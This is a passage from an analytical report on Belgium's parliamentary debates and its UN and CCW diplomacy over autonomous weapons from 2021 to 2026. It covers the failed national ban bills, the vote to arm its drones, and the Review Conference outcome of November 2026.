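The committee returned to the bill in 2022 and 2023 but did not vote until 17 April 2024. Verduyckt mainly argued that Belgium could set an example, as it had with landmines and cluster munitions. In his introduction, as Ponthier gives it, he said that Belgium "currently" chairs the UN group on these weapons. That was true when the committee first discussed the bill in May 2021, but Belgium had stopped chairing the group long before the vote, so the passage probably dates from the earlier meeting.

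Verduyckt cited Belgium's chairmanship of the Geneva talks as a reason to adopt a national ban before an international one. Others thought the work in Geneva made a national law less necessary. Pillen praised Belgium's leading role there at the 2021 hearing but was not convinced that the country needed its own ban, and Buysrogge did not want stricter rules than other countries had. The argument based on Belgium's role in Geneva was weaker by 2024, when the country no longer held the chair.

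Buysrogge now mainly objected that technology and the security situation had changed since 2018, and that protecting lives required investment in autonomous defences, such as automatic air defence, that could outperform systems with human input. Verduyckt answered that the bill concerned only offensive weapons aimed at people. Buysrogge had the stronger argument, because witnesses on both sides had told the committee in 2021 that the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons did not work. Hendrik Bogaert of the CD&V, who supported the bill, suggested a more practical distinction between systems that target objects and systems that target people. That test was close to what the Red Cross and Minor had recommended, and it would allow interceptors that shoot down missiles.

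The bill had enough votes to pass, with support from the socialists, the greens and Bogaert. The committee approved a new definition, closer to the Red Cross's, by 9 votes to 4. It also dropped the word "lethal", which Verduyckt considered out of step with recent international thinking. Darya Safai of the N-VA then requested a second reading, as the Chamber's rules allow, so the committee had to examine the bill again before it could go further.

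Parliament dissolved for the June elections before there was time to meet Safai's request, and the bill lapsed. The request was the immediate cause, but the committee had taken three years to reach a first vote. A long debate on arming drones also used up committee time as the dissolution approached. The Brussels Times, in *Belgium delays decision on arming future drones*, called the bill a casualty of that debate, which ended without a vote.

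### The rejection of March 2025

The Greens took up the idea in the new parliament. Aerts and Maouane (2024), in another *Proposition de loi modifiant la loi du 8 juin 2006*, defined the prohibited weapons as those that, without human control, can find and attack a person or "a target where a human is present". The last phrase would extend the ban well beyond anti-personnel weapons. The ban would cover a system that chose and attacked a crewed warship or aircraft by itself, but not one that intercepted only missiles.

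The war in Ukraine dominated the discussion. Theo Francken of the N-VA, who became defence minister in February 2025, argued that Ukraine needed such weapons to win and that Russia showed no restraint in using them. He called a complete ban on research and development unrealistic and gave as one reason that the Belgian arms manufacturer FN Herstal was already fully engaged in the field. In 2018, however, his party had assured the opposition that a ban would cover production.

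Staf Aerts, the bill's lead author, asked whether the same reasoning would apply if Russia used chemical weapons. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because nearly all states have renounced chemical weapons by treaty, while Belgium would have been alone in giving up autonomous weapons. Nawal Farih of the CD&V made this point, saying that Belgium must be able to fight on equal terms but should lead the effort for a worldwide ban. Alain Yzermans of Vooruit favoured the bill but warned against naivety. Kjell Vander Elst of Open Vld thought that the aim was noble but that reality was too harsh for it. Annick Ponthier of the far-right Vlaams Belang argued that investing in autonomous weapons was itself ethical, because it would counterbalance countries such as Iran and China.

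Aerts had unexpected support from the chief of defence, Belgium's most senior officer, who had written in an opinion for the committee that he was "in that sense" in favour of a ban on autonomous weapon systems. Aerts quoted only that sentence of the opinion in the debate, and it does not show which weapons the general meant or whether he wanted Belgium to act alone. Still, opponents would have found it difficult to claim that the armed forces rejected the idea of a ban.

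On 26 March 2025 the committee rejected each of the three substantive articles by 12 votes to 4. Only article 1 passed, and it merely states the constitutional basis, according to the rapporteur's report, *Proposition de loi modifiant la loi du 8 juin 2006* (Ponthier, 2025). Aerts repeatedly asked the governing parties to explain their vote and got no answer. *Commission rejects Groen proposal to ban 'killer robots'* (The Brussels Times) reports that Open Vld and Vlaams Belang said they opposed the proposal and the francophone socialists said they supported it.

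Ponthier gives no breakdown of the vote by party. The five governing parties (N-VA, MR, Les Engagés, Vooruit and CD&V) held nine of the committee's 17 seats, and Open Vld and Vlaams Belang held three more. That makes twelve, the same as the number of votes against. If those twelve members cast the votes against, Vooruit helped to defeat a ban it had proposed in the previous parliament.

### Arming the drones

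Meanwhile, during the coalition talks that ended in early 2025, the committee had approved a resolution to arm Belgium's drones. Belgium had ordered four MQ-9B SkyGuardians, which can carry weapons, from the United States. In October 2022 the army had found no legal or ethical obstacle to arming them, but the greens and socialists in the previous government resisted.

The new resolution came from Buysrogge, the lead author of the 2018 text. The Brussels Times reports in *Belgium finally agrees to arm its drone fleet* that all five parties then negotiating a government voted for it, as did Open Vld and Vlaams Belang, while the francophone socialists and the greens abstained and the far-left PVDA voted against. Vooruit secured an amendment requiring that armed drones always remain under human control. Supporters argued that armed drones would protect Belgian troops abroad and that the army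 should not fall behind its partners. Aerts warned that armed drones would lower the threshold for using force. The final decision on arming the drones lay with the next government, according to Belga News Agency in *Belgian parliament committee approves plan to arm military drones*.

Arming the SkyGuardians could conflict with the 2018 resolution, depending on how request 2 is read. If the request covers only fully automated armed drones, there is no conflict, because a SkyGuardian's operator decides when to fire, and the Vooruit amendment was meant to keep it that way. If it covers all armed drones, arming the SkyGuardians would still not strictly breach the resolution, because request 2 concerns what Belgium should campaign for abroad and request 3 does not cover drones. But Belgium would find it hard to ask other countries to give up a weapon it was acquiring itself.

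Buysrogge wrote both texts, which is another reason to prefer the narrow reading, though it does not show how the other members understood the request in 2018.

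## Belgium in Geneva and New York from 2022 to 2026: support for a binding treaty

Belgium no longer chaired the talks by 2022, so it could take sides again. In a working paper dated 8 August, Argentina and 22 other states (2022), including Belgium, committed to work for a prohibition on autonomous weapons that are "not sufficiently predictable or controllable to meet legal requirements". They wanted all other autonomous weapons to be subject to limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. They also wanted operators to know enough about a system to control it, and to be able to intervene and switch it off in time.

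This was the two-tier approach. In 2019 Belgium, Ireland and Luxembourg had listed four characteristics of unacceptable weapons but left open what should happen to other weapons. The 2022 paper is clearer about those other weapons but vaguer about which ones are unacceptable. A weapon either can or cannot redefine its own mission, which was one of the four characteristics, but governments could argue for years about whether it is "sufficiently" predictable.

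In the paper, the 23 states called for "rules and limits" and agreed that voluntary measures, such as sharing good practice, could complement international rules but not replace them. That position is hard to reconcile with a political declaration as the final result, which Belgium had called the most realistic option in 2018. But the paper does not use the words "legally binding", and a government could sign it without promising to negotiate a treaty.

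The signatories also expressed "deep disappointment" that the GGE had failed to agree on recommendations in 2021, when a Belgian ambassador chaired it. They warned that the CCW would remain a viable forum for dealing with these weapons only if its talks produced a substantive result that matched the urgency of the problem.

Belgium had supported a French and German declaration in 2018, but it did not sign the paper that France and Germany later submitted with five other European states (Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden, 2022). It signed a different paper with Austria, Chile, Mexico, Ireland, Luxembourg and Switzerland.

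### Resolutions and speeches in New York

A majority in the UN General Assembly can pass a resolution over the objections of Russia or the United States, but the resolution is not binding. Belgium has co-sponsored the resolutions on LAWS since 2023, according to Schelstraete, the foreign ministry official. The Assembly adopted the first in December 2023. Another, adopted in December 2024, led to informal consultations in 2025.

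Belgium was also one of 21 sponsors of a draft resolution on LAWS in October 2025. The sponsors asked the parties to the CCW to complete their work on the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". They noted in the preamble that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had called for a legally binding instrument, but did not call for one themselves. Belgium's sponsorship therefore shows that it wanted negotiations, but not what outcome it wanted.

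In its *Statement for the General Debate* on 14 October 2024, Belgium told the First Committee, which handles disarmament for the General Assembly, that it supported Guterres's call for a legal framework on autonomous weapons by 2026. "Science does not wait for the regulators", the delegate said, adding that armies were already introducing artificial intelligence on the battlefield and that states that wanted to regulate these systems had to act before they faced a fait accompli. Belgium also wanted to reach a wider audience than the GGE and discuss matters outside the group's mandate.

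In 2018 Belgium treated legal options as something to consider once the debate had matured, but six years later it cited the pace of technology as a reason not to wait. The speech also shows how much had changed since 2017 and 2021, when the Defence Ministry told MPs that fully autonomous weapons did not exist.

A year later, in one of its *Statements for debates in thematic clusters* (2025), Belgium told the same committee that decisions involving the use of force "must remain under meaningful human control". It asked for human accountability in the development, deployment and use of autonomous weapons, and argued that discussions in Geneva were mature enough for states to settle their remaining differences in negotiations on an instrument. The delegate also recalled that Belgium had been the first country to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Seven months earlier, the Chamber's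 defence committee had refused to add autonomous weapons to the weapons banned in Belgium.

### The rolling text and the joint statement

The draft that Belgium considered mature came out of a decision in 2023, when the parties to the CCW gave the GGE three years to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last four words allowed supporters and opponents of a treaty to work on the same draft. In 2024, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, combined the states' proposals into one document, which delegates called the rolling text. He revised it after each round of talks.

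By the end of 2025 it contained a definition, a section on humanitarian law, prohibitions on certain LAWS, conditions for the others, and provisions on accountability. Schelstraete says these elements have broad support but not full consensus. States still disagreed about whether the word "lethal" mattered, whether a weapon should be able to change its own mission, and whether every weapon needed a kill switch. Belgium had already taken a position on the last two points in its 2019 paper.

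In September 2025 Brazil read out a statement for 39 parties, including Belgium, and three observer states. According to Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), the rolling text was unfinished but already a "sufficient basis for negotiations". The states praised the text's two-tier structure, saw growing agreement on the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and said they were ready to start negotiating within the CCW.

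The annual meeting of the parties that November lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* records. The group put its statement on record as a working paper instead. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted it on behalf of 42 parties and two observers, so Belgium was now helping to lead the group. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria had joined since September. That brought the number of states behind the position to 46, by the count in Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?*

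France, Germany and Italy also supported the statement, which gave it much more weight than the 2022 paper. This broader support came with vaguer wording about the outcome. All 46 states wanted to negotiate "an instrument", which could mean a treaty or something weaker. The statement also omits Belgium's preferred phrase, "meaningful human control".

### What was left of the text in September 2026

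The GGE held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), In den Bosch opened it by asking delegations for agreement on the elements, "nothing less, but also nothing more". Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that by that week 76 states, 70 of them parties to the CCW, had supported negotiations based on the draft. Those 70 are a majority of the 128 parties, but the group needed consensus.

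It reached consensus in the early hours of Saturday, after deleting a good deal of text. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the American and Russian delegations pushed to remove or weaken provisions with wide support. A few days later, several delegations listed the losses at a meeting of the Review Conference's preparatory committee. The United Nations transcript records that Ireland regretted the loss of references to predictability, reliability, traceability and ethics, and of legal reviews for modified weapons. Brazil complained that the language on prohibitions had become weaker. The Red Cross had wanted bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, but the elements included neither.

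Some of these losses affected Belgium's declared priorities. Schelstraete lists legal review and ethical considerations among the points Belgium stressed in Geneva. The ban Belgium had endorsed in 2022 depended on predictability, a word that no longer appeared in the elements.

States had also made substantial gains. They had agreed for the first time on a working description of LAWS. They had accepted that the lawful use of these weapons requires control and human judgement, and that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. France and Spain said the two-tier structure was still in place, but Cuba disagreed.

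### A two-tier treaty and the ban requested in 2018

A treaty on this model would differ from the worldwide ban that the Chamber had requested. For example, an army might release a munition that circles a marked area for an hour and attacks any vehicle its sensors recognise as a tank, without a human choosing the target. Under the definition the greens used in 2016, this is a fully autonomous weapon, and a ban on such weapons would outlaw it. Under a two-tier treaty, the army could probably keep it if it behaved predictably and the limits on time, area and type of target were strict enough. Italy described the control required by the September elements as something a human exercises "directly or indirectly", which could also permit such a weapon.

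The difference almost disappears under the Defence Ministry's narrow definition. The munition would not count as a killer robot, because a commander decides where and for how long it operates. The first tier of the treaty would almost certainly prohibit the few weapons that did count. The Chamber never defined killer robots, so both readings of its request are possible, but the name suggests a machine that decides for itself whom to kill. Campaigners and most MPs understood it that way in 2018, and by that definition Belgium has been seeking less than a ban.

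In other respects Belgium has been seeking more than the Chamber, which asked only for a ban on use. The 23 states behind the 2022 paper also wanted nobody to develop or deploy unlawful autonomous weapons, and Schelstraete lists the inclusion of development among Belgium's priorities. A treaty would also regulate the many weapons that fall just short of a prohibition, which the Chamber did not address.

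The discussion no longer included armed drones. No text that Belgium signed or sponsored after 2021 contains a ban on drones controlled by a human pilot, although request 2, on its wider reading, would cover them.

Belgium explained why it wanted rules and why it wanted them soon, but not why it preferred regulating some autonomous weapons to banning them all. The 2022 paper comes closest to giving a reason. Its signatories tied the prohibition to weapons that cannot meet legal requirements, so weapons that can meet them need only limits. Belgium's two speeches in New York do not mention the Chamber's resolution.

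### From an impartial paper to the seven-state proposal

The preparatory committee met from 7 to 9 September 2026. On the first day Belgium presented a paper, written with France, Germany and Singapore, on what the Review Conference might decide. The Belgian delegate said the four governments had tried to describe the options impartially and did not "advocate for a given preferred outcome", according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026). They considered only options within the CCW. Belgium said they did this work because a decade of talks had produced a large body of agreed language and the conference now had to make progress towards "effective multilateral governance" of LAWS.

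Among the other delegations, Brazil said it would be unacceptable simply to extend the GGE's mandate. Panama wanted to explore another option, Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of the parties can call a special conference on a new protocol.

The paper's co-authors help explain its neutrality. Singapore warned the next day that a premature treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building the weapons stayed out. France was willing to negotiate an instrument but would accept a weaker mandate if consensus required it. Belgium could not have written its own preference into a paper it wrote with those two governments. Belgium also stayed silent in the debate on 8 September, when Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama all called for negotiations.

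About five weeks later Belgium joined those six in a formal proposal to negotiate a new protocol on autonomous weapons. As Løvold describes it, an expert group open to all parties would meet in Geneva for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol to the annual meeting later that year. The seven wanted to move much faster than the GGE, which had met for only ten days a year since 2024.

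A CCW protocol is a treaty that binds the states that accept it, so the proposal was unambiguous about legal force, unlike the 2022 paper and the 2025 joint statement. It was also close to the call for a CCW protocol that the greens had wanted in the 2018 resolution but the majority had left out.

Unlike the greens, who had specified what the protocol should ban, the seven states listed no prohibitions or restrictions. They said only that negotiators should build on the GGE's conclusions, in particular the elements agreed in September. This was tactically sensible, since a list of banned weapons would have given opponents more to attack before talks began. It also meant that negotiators would start from a text that American and Russian objections had already weakened.

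Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, praised the seven states for their political will and urged other states to join them. The Red Cross also welcomed the initiative. Løvold expected the United States and Russia to press for voluntary measures, for a consensus rule that would give each of them a veto, and for an extension of the talks with no firm end date.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

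The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Nearly 100 countries supported negotiations on binding rules, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The countries that had asked for a negotiating mandate in September included the seven as well as Colombia, Cuba, Norway, the Philippines, South Africa and Sri Lanka.

Russia had been the most openly opposed. It told the preparatory committee that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, that existing law was enough, and that each state should decide how humans control its weapons. It wanted any new group to remain a forum for discussion. The United States was more flexible about the wording of a mandate but wanted several more years of legal and technical work, with states voluntarily sharing information on their practice. India also wanted more time to deliberate,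 and warned against stigmatising new technologies. Japan and South Korea stressed the need to keep the major powers involved, and the United Kingdom wanted a way forward that had broad support and preserved the consensus reached in September.

The talks ran overnight and ended early on Saturday 21 November. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the 128 parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, described the decision as an agreement to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years.

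| | Proposal by Belgium and six others | Decision of the conference |
|---|---|---|
| Task | negotiate a protocol | "elaborate" a possible accord |
| Legal force | binding | undecided |
| Target date | 2027 | 2028 |

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement, though she conceded that people might see the glass as half full or half empty. There is some reason for optimism, because the GGE's earlier task was to list elements that an instrument might contain, and the parties have now set a date and agreed to work on the instrument itself. But a state that opposes a treaty can spend the two years steering the work towards a code of conduct and can veto anything stronger.

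In *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, Stanciuc (2026) blames Russia for the failure to start formal negotiations. Activists quoted by ABC News blamed the United States as well. The two-year schedule is closer to the American request for a mandate of several years than to Belgium's plan for a draft in 2027.

The result also ended any hope of meeting the 2026 deadline that Belgium had supported in New York. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported that In den Bosch had already admitted in March that states would realistically miss it. ABC News describes the deadline as one only for launching negotiations, but states missed that too.

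The only representative of the seven whom ABC News quotes on the outcome is Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, who said, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy". Belgium had said much the same in 2024, but the report contains no Belgian reaction. In 2022 Belgium and its partners had made the CCW's future as a forum depend on a substantive result. Two more years of work on a text that may never bind anyone is a poor result by that standard, and it strengthens the case for the options outside the convention, which Belgium's September paper left out.
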